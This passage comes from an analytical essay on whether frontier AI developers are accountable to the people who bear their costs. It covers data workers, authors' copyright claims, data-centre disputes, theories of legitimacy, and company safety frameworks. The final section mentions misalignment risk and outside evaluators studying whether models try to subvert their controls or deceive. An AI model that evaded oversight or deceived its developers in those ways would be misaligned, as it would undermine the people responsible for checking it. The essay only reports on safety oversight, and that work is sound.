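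The four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They had no easy way to hold OpenAI accountable, because Sama employed them and OpenAI said Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care. TIME served as the forum, and bad publicity was the only likely sanction. In July 2023 former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. A parliament can question a company more forcefully than a magazine can, but it has little power over an American client. Sama had also already ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early.

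Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year after losing their jobs, and a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed over 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company that had not employed the moderators, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024.

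These moderators reviewed social media posts rather than preparing data for a frontier model, and the appeal court decided only where Meta could face trial. But if the ruling is a guide for data workers too, a developer cannot escape a country's labour courts just by hiring them through a contractor.

### Authors whose books trained Claude

Authors started from a stronger legal position, because copyright gives each of them an individual right and American law sets damages for violating it. In August 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude.

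In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The authors suing Anthropic feared competition from AI-written books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. But he ruled that fair use did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites and keeping them in a permanent library.

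Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial over the pirated copies, and Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers about 482,000 works and pays roughly $3,000 for each, before lawyers' fees. For most trade books, author and publisher split the money equally unless they agree otherwise. The law allows damages between $750 and $150,000 per work when infringement is wilful, so the payment is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum, which would have totalled some $72 billion.

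Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain Claude, and Alsup's ruling that the training itself was lawful remained in place. The authors gave up only their claims over past copying and did not license their books for future use.

A book qualified only if its copyright owner had registered it in the United States in time, which excluded many foreign and self-published writers. The eligible works equal about 7% of the copies downloaded, although many of those were duplicates. Authors who qualified got accountability with a real sanction, but only for how Anthropic had obtained their books. They got no say over whether a company may train AI on their work.

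### How often the companies invoked humanity's benefit

| Case | Who bears the cost | Forum | Answer owed | Possible sanction | Companies' main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI in Southaven | People near the turbines | Federal court | Why the turbines need no air permits | Shutdown, pollution controls, daily penalties | The state exempted the turbines and the NAACP cannot sue |
| Stargate in Saline Township | Residents, especially those next to the site | Township board, then county court | Why farmland should hold a data centre | Refusal, until the board settled; now enforcement of the settlement | Zoning law, taxes and jobs |
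| Data workers in Kenya | Workers who read harmful material | Press, parliament, labour court | Why pay was low and psychological care poor | Bad publicity, damages | The contractor was responsible |
| Authors | Owners of the copied books | Federal court | What right Anthropic had to copy them | Damages, destruction of files | Fair use |

None of the companies argued mainly that their projects would benefit humanity. xAI cited an exemption for trailers. The Justice Department did look beyond Southaven, but only to the security of the United States. In its statement about the Saline Township tax break, Oracle promised "billions of dollars of tax revenues", along with growth and jobs, according to WXYZ. Oracle (2025) had already told residents that the campus would create 2,500 union construction jobs and about 450 permanent ones, and would contribute about $300 million a year towards making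 energy more affordable. Fortune (2026) reported that Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, praised the campus for the same jobs.

The larger story did come up in Saline, though rarely. WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fullen, Oracle's vice president of community engagement, who hoped for a discussion of how AI projects could "help us cure diseases, advance the things that we need as a species". She also gave assurances about water and electricity, almost a year after the settlement. In January, Oracle (2026) had called Saline and other host communities "trailblazers" who were strengthening American leadership in AI. Like OpenAI's account of Pike County, this description treats a place as important because of its part in a larger history, but here that history is a nation's.

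OpenAI made the clearest appeal to its mission in the Kenyan case. When TIME asked about the workers, a spokesperson began with the company's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", then said that somebody had to classify harmful text to make AI safer. This fits Lyotard's pattern closely, because the workers' distress becomes a step towards a good that everyone will share. But OpenAI was addressing an American magazine's readers, and it did not tell the workers that humanity's benefit justified their pay.

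Anthropic also invoked its larger purpose in public statements rather than in court, where it argued for fair use. After the settlement, its deputy general counsel said that Anthropic remained committed to safe AI that would advance scientific discovery and solve complex problems. The authors who sued had already invoked the mission in their complaint. They noted that Anthropic presented itself as a company for the public benefit, and argued that downloading pirated books was inconsistent with that.

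This evidence counts against the idea that a grand narrative is what enables frontier developers to override local people. Saline's board yielded because of property law and the fear of damages, not because anybody persuaded it that AGI would benefit humanity. Related Digital's lawsuit would be just as strong without any mission statements.

The evidence from courts is weaker than it looks, however, because benefiting humanity is not a legal defence for lacking an air permit. A company's lawyers would leave that argument out even if its executives fully believed it. The township is a better test because Oracle and Related Digital could make any argument they liked to its residents, and they mostly chose taxes, jobs and electricity bills.

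A defender of the thesis could reply that the story may already have helped OpenAI elsewhere, by attracting researchers and political support without which nobody would have wanted 250 acres of Saline farmland. The evidence from OpenAI's former employees gives this some support. But it is a more modest claim, that the story helps create companies powerful enough to prevail locally by ordinary means.

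### What local forums cannot do

Local forums need more than additional power, because they have faults of their own. One is the risk of capture, in which the people a forum is supposed to control come to direct it. Mississippi's regulator exempted xAI on a reading of the rules that a federal judge later rejected, and the state's governor supported the Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit. This is consistent with capture, but the regulator may also have made an honest mistake. Saline's board was independent enough to refuse the project but could not afford to defend its refusal.

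Angry residents can put improper pressure on a forum as well. In *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*, Figueroa Nogueira (2026) reported credible death threats against the city council in Marshall, Michigan, and counted at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities who had faced recall campaigns over data centres. Only one, Elaine Ferris of Mason, appeared likely to face a vote in November. Ferris said she had been trying to protect her city by writing rules before a developer arrived. Laws against exclusionary zoning exist partly because a community can selfishly veto something that people elsewhere need.

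A community that wins may pass the burden to another. In Texas, cities have zoning powers, but counties usually cannot block development. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that almost half of the data centres planned in the state would be in unincorporated areas, outside any city, compared with 12% of existing ones. Hill County tried to impose a moratorium anyway and withdrew it about a week after a developer sued. The shift means that more of the burden will fall where residents have less power to object, though it does not prove that developers are avoiding city councils, since they have several reasons to build on cheap rural land.

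The burden can also shift from one resource to another. Saline won a promise that the data centre would not use evaporative cooling, which consumes a lot of water. Tim Bruneau, a resident, worried that the alternative would use more electricity, and a University of Michigan report supports this concern. If he is right, the township has protected its own wells by increasing demand on a power grid that it shares with people who had no part in the settlement.

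Accountability to particular people is most seriously limited when risks fall on everyone. Suppose Saline's residents had voted unanimously for the campus. They could have accepted the noise and the loss of farmland on their own behalf, but a township of 2,277 people cannot consent for 8 billion to the risk of catastrophe from models that OpenAI might train there. Rejecting the campus would not have protected the rest of the world either, because OpenAI could have trained the same models at another site.

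Local forums are therefore the wrong place to decide how capable AI should become. The July letter from laboratory employees had the opposite limitation, because an international agreement on pace might reduce a danger to everyone but would not help a family in Southaven get an air permit enforced. People need both local and international forums because neither can replace the other.

### Fraser and Nicholson on large structures

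The philosophers Nancy Fraser and Linda Nicholson raised a similar problem with Lyotard's theory. In *Social Criticism without Philosophy* (1988), they agreed with him that no single philosophy of history can be the foundation for social criticism, but they thought he was wrong to leave critics with only little narratives and local judgements. Some injustices, such as those of gender, race and class, run through many institutions. A critic who may examine each institution only in its own terms can describe every instance of such an injustice without identifying the pattern.

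The objection applies to all of these cases. One Kenyan worker's story can show what the work was like, but not why $12.50 became $2. Explaining that requires an account of outsourcing, unemployment in Nairobi and the bargaining power of clients who can move a contract to another country. Similarly, Saline's settlement looks like one township's bad luck unless it is compared with Hill County, where a lawsuit also ended local resistance.

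Fraser and Nicholson proposed theories that could be as large as the problem required, but still historical, open to correction and specific about the societies they described. They did not want to bring back grand narratives. Figueroa Nogueira's count of recall campaigns is a small example of evidence that is specific and open to correction. It covers eight communities, and another reporter could check it and find that she missed one. A claim about humanity's direction is much harder to correct.

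Their argument seems right, and it weakens Lyotard's proposal more than his diagnosis. Someone can doubt the story that AGI will benefit everyone and still need a large theory to explain who bears its burdens. Lyotard might have worried that local stories would become subordinate to this theory too, and critics of AI companies do sometimes treat a township as a mere illustration of corporate power, though some Saline residents may have wanted the jobs. Fraser and Nicholson's requirement that theories stay open to correction offers some protection if the people a theory describes can help correct it.

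### What local claims still achieve

Local claims have changed what companies do, even where they have not stopped a project. The neighbours of the Saline campus have a noise limit and a promise about their wells that a court can enforce. Anthropic paid copyright owners a sum that any developer considering using a pirate library will now have to take into account. Judge Brown's decision that turbines on trailers can need permits gives people near other data centres a new argument, although courts elsewhere may disagree.

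These claims also reveal facts that a company has little reason to volunteer. Far fewer people would know what 27 turbines might emit if the NAACP hadn't sued. Saline's residents might have paid less attention to the project's ninefold rise in value without a board that had to vote publicly on a tax break.

Objections in enough places can become a political problem for the industry. Planet Detroit cited polling in July 2026 in which only 14% of Americans supported data centres in their own communities. By the end of November, Wayne County had halted work at a Google site and campaigners expected Michigan's next administration to impose a statewide moratorium, according to Blitchok (2026) in *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout*. One of Oracle's two chief executives also admitted that the industry had dealt badly with communities. Construction in Saline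 Township continued and was due to finish in 2027.

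## Whether benefit to humanity can justify costs that people did not agree to

Saline Township first refused the campus, then gave in because it could not afford a lawsuit. That does not settle whether anyone had the right to build the campus against the residents' wishes. A developer that believes in its mission could argue that the residents lose a little and humanity gains a great deal. This argument raises an old problem in political philosophy, which is how far the goodness of a project entitles its owners to impose it on people who never agreed to it.

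### A good enterprise and the right to impose it

The political philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), argued that most of his contemporaries had merged two different judgements about states. Justifying a state means showing people who object to having one that this kind of state is morally acceptable and better than none. Showing that a state is legitimate means showing that it has a right to rule particular people, including the right to impose duties on them and use force if they disobey. Simmons found the distinction in John Locke, who thought that only a person's own free consent could give a state that right over them.

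Simmons meant legitimacy as a moral status, not a belief. He pointed out that if people's loyalty were enough, a state could acquire the right to rule them by indoctrinating them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a belief, but warns that "legitimacy cannot be presumed from utility", and cites social media platforms, whose power over the public has provoked a backlash despite their usefulness. On either definition, a useful product is not enough to establish legitimacy.

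Simmons compared the state to a business. A firm can be efficient, generous and fair to its willing customers and still have no right to make you a customer. Doing people favours they didn't ask for doesn't give anyone a right to direct them either. Simmons also considered an enterprise that would collapse unless unwilling people took part, and concluded that it had no right to force them. The same conclusion would apply to a company that argued that AGI will never arrive if communities keep refusing data centres.

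He called a judgement "generic" if it concerns an institution's virtues or its effects on people as a whole, and "transactional" if it concerns the institution's history with one individual. The claim that AGI will benefit all of humanity is a generic judgement. Whether Oracle and OpenAI may put a campus so close to Kathryn Haushalter's home is a transactional question, and the answer may differ for her neighbour who sold the land.

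Unlike a state, a frontier developer gives its neighbours no orders and only exposes them to noise, exhaust or danger, but this difference does not help the company much. Locke allowed any number of people to form a political society without asking everyone else, because doing so left everyone else as free as before. Simmons likewise thought people could set up states and insurance companies among themselves as long as they did not harm outsiders. OpenAI's investors, employees and customers have agreed to deal with it, but people who breathe the exhaust from a data centre's turbines are affected without having agreed to anything.

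Simmons also suggested that states could excuse unwilling residents from most duties and give them fewer benefits in return. A developer could do something similar for authors by leaving their books out of its training data, but it cannot exempt anyone from the risk of a global catastrophe. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "calculated bet", but some of what it puts at risk belongs to people who did not agree to the bet.

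Simmons's most useful argument for a developer, near the end of his article, is that some acts are justified whoever performs them. For example, anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a swimmer who is about to sink it, without any special authority to decide who lives. A safety-minded company could claim to be in a similar emergency because careless rivals are about to build something dangerous. It would have to show that there is no time to consult anyone, that nothing milder would work and that its own scaling reduces the danger. The last point is especially hard to show if the company's success makes its rivals hurry.

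Simmons believed that no existing state is legitimate, since none has the free consent of even most of its subjects. Every democracy fails this test, so failing it does not show that AI companies are unusually bad. Fives, in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, replied that legitimate authority can have several grounds, including distributive justice. If that is right, a developer may not need everyone's consent, but it still needs more than a large total benefit. It might have to show, for example, that it shares benefits and burdens fairly. Simmons's distinction therefore holds even if his consent requirement is too strict.

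### Authority that serves people's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way to justify authority without consent. He revised and defended this "service conception" in *The Problem of Authority*. Its central condition, the normal justification thesis, is that I have authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following my directives than by following your own judgement. Raz added that acting on the right reasons in the matter must be more important than deciding for yourself. When both conditions hold, my directive replaces your own weighing of the reasons, just as a patient who trusts a pharmacist takes the prescribed dose rather than averaging it with her own guess.

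This is a promising theory for a company with rare expertise. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. Most people already have reason to avoid dangerous software, and they would probably do better at this by following a developer's warning than by guessing which uses are safe.

But under the theory, authority covers only particular people and subjects, and extends only as far as the expertise does. To claim authority over the pace of AI, a developer would have to show that its decisions serve other people's reasons better than their own choices would, despite its commercial interest in speed, and that people have no strong claim to decide the matter themselves. A developer may pass both tests on a technical question, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon. How much danger to accept for earlier cures and whether a township should keep its farmland are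 different kinds of questions, because people who disagree about them may simply want different things.

Raz's theory supports authority over developers more strongly than authority held by them. If each company has reason to avoid a disaster but competition discourages it from slowing down alone, as the signers of the July letter warned, all of them might do better under a common rule. A regulator that could enforce such a rule would then meet Raz's central condition more easily than any single company.

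Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objected that Raz gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If your neighbour is much better with money than you are, you would be wise to follow her tips, but she has no right to demand that you do, and you don't wrong her by ignoring them. A developer's better judgement might likewise be a reason to listen to the developer without giving it a right to decide.

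Even if Raz can answer Darwall's objection, his theory explains only why someone should follow good instructions. It does not explain why the person who gives them may run turbines next door.

### The people who lose if nobody builds

Consequentialists, who judge decisions by their results, would object to the way Simmons set up the problem. Refusing to build is also a decision, and it may harm people who had no part in it. The residents of Saline did not agree to live beside a campus, but somebody with a disease that AI could have cured did not agree to wait for the cure either. Death is just as bad for that patient whether people caused it or only allowed it.

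This is a strong argument, and critics of AI companies too often treat delay as harmless. It also explains why consent can't be an absolute requirement. A government that needed every citizen's permission could never build a railway or a sewer, and many people would be worse off.

However, a developer that relies on consequentialism has to accept the whole theory. As Simmons noted, a theory that tells people to maximise the good justifies only the best option available. If a company could fit better pollution controls to a campus for a modest sum, or build it where fewer people live, then the original plan is wrong even if it would do more good than harm. The company would have to compare its plan with those alternatives and also with building more slowly.

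It would also have to count the chance of disaster. Suppose that scaling faster brings medical advances forward by a year and saves 10 million lives, but also makes it slightly more likely that AI will kill all 8 billion people. Ten million is one 800th of 8 billion, so the expected gains and losses are equal if faster scaling adds 0.125 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Above that figure, it would be expected to kill more people than it saves, even without counting anyone who would have been born later. If advanced AI would also prevent other disasters, such as a pandemic, the break-even figure would be higher.

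Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within an eighth of a percentage point. A consequentialist may still favour scaling despite this uncertainty, but the size of the promised benefit does not settle whether it is justified.

### Who should have a say

If the calculation is so uncertain, perhaps the people affected should make the decision. Many democratic theorists accept an "all-affected principle", under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. The principle has appeal in Southaven, whose residents breathe the exhaust from another state's data centre.

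The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle is much harder to limit than it looks. Who is affected depends partly on what the voters decide, so nobody could draw up the list of voters without already knowing the result. If Saline turns a campus away, the developer may build it in another county, giving people there a stake they would not have had if Saline had agreed.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restated his solution of including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. He accepted this as an ideal but acknowledged that it may be politically impossible. He also thought it harmless to include people with nothing at stake, since they would vote at random and not change the outcome.

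A worldwide vote is easier to defend for AGI than for a township's roads, because both the cures and the catastrophe could reach everyone. Goodin's finding therefore counts against a company that decides for humanity without asking. But it also weakens the neighbours' position, since they would be a tiny minority of voters. In the earlier example, where a site's expected benefit was $219 million, each of 8 billion people would gain less than three cents while each of 50,000 neighbours lost $5,000. If everyone had one vote and voted in their own interest, the neighbours would lose overwhelmingly.

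Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, proposed weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Each neighbour's vote would then outweigh those of about 180,000 other people, and the neighbours would win by 250 million to 219 million. These figures are the same as the total losses and gains in dollars. If people vote only in their own interests, a weighted vote therefore gives the same answer as adding up costs and benefits, and protects a minority no better.

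People who do not yet exist can't vote. Goodin considered giving them guardians, as courts do for children. A guardian has to know what the other person's interests are and be willing to act on them when they conflict with the guardian's own. Anthropic's commitment to humanity "in the long run" somewhat resembles an offer to be such a guardian. The company may know what future people's interests are, but its need for revenue makes it doubtful that it would put those interests ahead of its own.

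Goodin returned to the problem in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), where he asked why people vote alongside those who live near them. He answered that neighbours usually deal with one another more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more subjects than strangers do. Distance matters only for this reason. It still helps predict who will hear a data centre's cooling fans, but it is almost no help in predicting whom a new AI model will affect.

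He also stressed that the all-affected principle identifies who should vote on a matter, but not whether the matter should be put to a vote. A developer can therefore reply that companies don't normally put their investments to a vote, even when competitors and customers have a great deal at stake. A critic then needs a further principle to explain when a private decision becomes a public one. Plausibly, it does so when it imposes a serious danger on people who cannot avoid it.

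### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), protects minorities better than voting or adding up benefits. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match to a huge audience. Scanlon thought the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his.

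Scanlon's test compares one person's claim with another's, so a developer cannot justify a neighbour's $5,000 loss by adding up three-cent benefits to 8 billion people. But the benefits of AI would not be shared equally. If a campus gave one patient a real chance of surviving, she could have a stronger claim than a neighbour who has to put up with noise in the garden. A developer would therefore be more likely to pass the test by focusing less on humanity and more on the person who would lose most if this particular site did not exist.

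Simmons would point out that even if nobody could reasonably reject a principle, nobody may have accepted it. He thought appeals to what people would choose borrowed their force from real consent. That objection is fair, but contractualists can reply that requiring real consent gives everyone a veto, including people who refuse unreasonably.

They disagree among themselves about risk. Suppose a data centre's exhaust gives each of a million people a one in 100,000 chance of an early death, so that about ten of them will die. Each of the million also gets cheap AI services that are worth more to them than avoiding so small a risk.

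*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defended the "ex ante" view, which assesses objections before anyone knows who will be unlucky. At that point everybody expects to gain, so nobody can reasonably object. The "ex post" view assesses objections after the harm has happened. By then ten people have lost their lives, while the others would only have lost a convenient service, so the ten could reject any principle that allowed the exhaust.

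The ex post view seems to forbid ordinary activities such as driving and flying, which will certainly kill somebody. The ex ante view gives too much weight to whether the victims can be identified beforehand. If a genetic test identified the ten vulnerable people in advance, emitting the same exhaust would become wrong, though it would kill the same people. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposed counting both the harm that happens and the risk people have to live under. A family in Southaven could then complain about years of living with the danger even if nobody fell ill, and someone who did fall ill would have a much stronger complaint.

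The dispute also affects what a company owes people after it harms them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If a risk was acceptable to everyone beforehand, without any promise of payment, it is hard to see what grounds the victims have for claiming compensation later. Most people think victims are owed something, which counts against the ex ante view, or at least against using it alone.

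Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, which creates a further problem. The "objective" version of the ex ante view in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discounts a complaint by the real chance of harm, not by anyone's uncertainty about it. If a doctor guesses that there is a 1% chance that a sealed vial contains poison, she is describing her own ignorance, because the vial's contents are already fixed. Similarly, if a finished model already has a dangerous flaw that its makers have missed, their low estimate of the risk would not, on the objective view, weaken the complaints of the people in danger.

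Ex ante contractualism also does not distinguish between people dying separately and dying together. A one in 100,000 risk to each of 8 billion people could mean about 80,000 separate deaths, or a one in 100,000 chance that everyone dies at once. Each person faces the same risk in both cases. Yet if everyone dies, nobody remains to receive compensation or learn from the mistake, and there are no future generations. A developer that shows only that each person's risk is small leaves out much of what makes extinction terrible.

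### Research subjects and landowners

Medical research and road building both place burdens on some people for the public good. Researchers need somebody to take the first dose of a new drug, and governments need land for roads. Society has settled on very different rules for the two.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, first adopted in 1964, states that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research subjects. Subjects may take risks for other people's benefit, but researchers must explain those risks and obtain free consent. An independent committee must approve the study first, subjects may withdraw at any time, and those who are harmed should receive treatment and compensation. These rules address abuses such as the study in Tuskegee, Alabama, where American government doctors watched syphilis go untreated in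 hundreds of Black men for 40 years and deceived them about the study.

Since 1996, American regulations have let researchers test certain emergency treatments without consent when patients cannot give it, for example during cardiac arrest. The patients must be in a life-threatening condition and stand to benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the community where the trial will happen and publish their plans in advance. So even when consent is impossible, the value of the knowledge does not justify the research by itself.

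A developer could rightly object that its neighbours are not research subjects. Researchers use a subject's body to learn something, and OpenAI is not trying to learn how a power plant's pollution affects the people nearby. The analogy with research is closer when a company releases a new kind of model partly to find out how people will misuse it. It is closest for catastrophic risk, where a company tests whether it can control a system and everyone else would suffer if it failed.

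Compulsory purchase, which Americans call eminent domain, gives more support to the developers' case. A government may take a family's house for a railway even if they refuse to sell at any price, whereas a research subject's refusal would decide the matter. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution permits this only for "public use" and with "just compensation", and the owner can challenge the taking in court.

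Americans have argued for decades over whether a private company's project can count as public use. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Connecticut city could take homes for private redevelopment that it expected to bring jobs and tax revenue. Many states then tightened their own rules. In 2006, Ohio's Supreme Court held that economic benefit alone does not justify a taking, and Michigan's voters amended their constitution to forbid the government from taking land to transfer to a private owner for economic development. The amendment requires the government to pay at least 125% of market value when it takes someone's main home for a permitted purpose.

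In Ohio (Pike County) and Michigan (Saline), even a government could not seize a house for a private data centre on the basis of the jobs and taxes that companies promise. Developers have not needed that power so far because they could buy or lease land from willing owners. The burdens then fall on neighbours, who have sold nothing and are not owed compensation merely because a private sale went ahead. English law partly fills a similar gap for public works. Under the Land Compensation Act 1973, homeowners can claim for value lost through noise or fumes from a new road, even if the road takes none of their land.

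| Condition | Medical research | Compulsory purchase | Frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required, with narrow exceptions | Not required | Staff, investors and most users agree; many neighbours and most of the public have not |
| Who approves it | An independent ethics committee | A public authority, which courts can overrule | Public bodies approve many sites; companies decide for themselves whether to train more capable models |
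| Compensation | Treatment and payment for injury | The property's value, sometimes more | Payments to some communities and authors; impossible after a global catastrophe |
| Way out | Withdrawal at any time | A challenge in court | Lawsuits over sites and copied books; no escape from a worldwide risk |

Frontier development comes closest to meeting these conditions when a company builds a data centre through a proper public process. Saline came fairly close, although its board's freedom to refuse proved fragile. xAI's project in Southaven did worse because the company ran turbines there without air permits. The decision to build more dangerous models meets almost none of the conditions. Neither practice is a precedent for letting a private company put everyone at risk on its own judgement.

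### When the benefit is enough

Benefit to humanity can be a good reason to allow frontier development, and even to permit a data centre that its neighbours oppose, but it does not give the company a right to make that decision for them. A public authority with a real power to refuse has to make it, after hearing from the people who will bear the burden. The company should then avoid whatever harm it can at reasonable cost and compensate people for the rest. Under those conditions, a resident who still objects may have lost something without being wronged.

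This result does not depend on Simmons's strict demand for consent. A consequentialist has reason to want the same safeguards, because a company that profits from scaling is likely to overestimate the benefits and overlook cheaper ways to protect its neighbours. A contractualist would add that some harms are too serious to impose for the sake of smaller benefits, no matter how many people enjoy them, so nobody should have to breathe dangerous air to give others a slightly better chatbot.

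The arguments are less decisive about catastrophic risks. Compensation is useless in a catastrophe and nobody can opt out of the risk, so the usual conditions for overriding someone's refusal cannot all hold. But a rule against imposing any risk of disaster, however tiny, would forbid much biological research and might stop people from preventing larger disasters. Philosophers have not agreed on what level of risk is acceptable, or on how to set that level when experts' estimates differ widely.

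They also do not settle what a careful developer may do if a reckless rival is months from building something lethal and no government will act. The lifeboat argument would then have some force, though the developer itself would be judging whether there was an emergency. And if the world did hold Goodin's universal vote and 60% chose to accept the risk, the other 40% would have had a fair say but would still have no way to escape the risk.

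## Published safety commitments and whether they break the comparison

Frontier developers publish rules about which dangers they test for, how often they test and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, so they do not ask everyone else to accept a risk of catastrophe purely on trust. These rules are the strongest reason to doubt that Lyotard's theory fits the companies, since grand narratives about humanity's destiny do not usually include commitments to regular testing.

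### The objection from concrete promises

A grand narrative, such as the coming of socialism or the emancipation of the people, can always be fulfilled later, so no failure today refutes it. The promise that AGI will benefit everyone may work in the same way. But the companies that make this promise also publish thresholds, tests and deadlines, so anyone can compare what they did with what they wrote. A company that misses a deadline cannot excuse the delay as a step toward the promised future.

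In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and listed where it had fallen short. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show everything it can do. Condorcet's vision of a free humanity set no deadlines that could be missed. If the objection is right, the talk of benefiting humanity is only a preamble, and people should judge developers by the rules that constrain them.

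That depends on whether the rules constrain them. A published commitment is a public promise specific enough that someone could later say whether the company kept it. To test one, it helps to ask whom it binds, what they must do, what triggers the duty, who checks, and what happens if they fail.

A landlord who promises in a lease to repair the boiler within three days of a complaint has answered all five questions, while one who says only that tenants' comfort matters has answered none. The lease binds the landlord to make the repair, the three days start with the complaint, the tenant can feel whether the radiators are warm, and a court can award damages if the repair isn't made.

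### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists capabilities dangerous enough to need extra protection and explains how the company will respond to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, in settings where it could do great damage. The fourth is AI that automates research, including AI research.

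Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on these dangers and explain whether the benefits of its models justify them. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will build or release. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the board, only if a major part of Anthropic's case is that rivals' models pose similar dangers.

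Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show its own models are safe. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or helps to double the pace of AI progress. The policy does not promise a delay in a close race against a careless rival, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

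The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must approve it before general release.

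All three companies have tied their promises to what rivals do. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to keep overall risk from rising meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The argument for scaling that somebody will build AGI anyway therefore also limits the promises meant to restrain scaling.

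In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions.

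OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as assessors. Each assessment has an agreed subject, and some have an end date. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

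The nearest deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed in September. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

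The table applies the five questions to the promises themselves, leaving aside statutes that now give some frameworks legal force.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | What they must do | Trigger | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Stop competing with a safer project and assist it | The project comes close to AGI | OpenAI | None named |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Publish Risk Reports; delay some models | Every three to six months; for delay, a clear lead or careful rivals | Anthropic's leaders; outsiders in some cases | Internal correction; possible public notice |
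| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Put safeguards in place | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" | OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board | None named |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Approve a safety case before general release | A model reaches a critical capability level | An internal governance body | None named |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Anthropic | Give evaluators employee-like access | None needed, since access is continuous | METR | Bad publicity |
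| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Give access for agreed investigations | The start of each agreed project | The four assessors | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Form safety teams and hire auditors | December 31, 2026 | The White House, which set the date | Political pressure; no legal penalty |

Most of the commitments specify who must act and what they must do. They are much weaker on how compliance is checked and what happens after a breach. Until this autumn, a company's own officers usually decided whether it had kept its commitments, and they could also change the wording.

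### The promise to stand aside

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it would require the company to give up more than any other commitment in the table would. It is also the hardest to check. The project has to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI offered a better-than-even chance of success within two years only as an example of what a typical triggering condition "might be".

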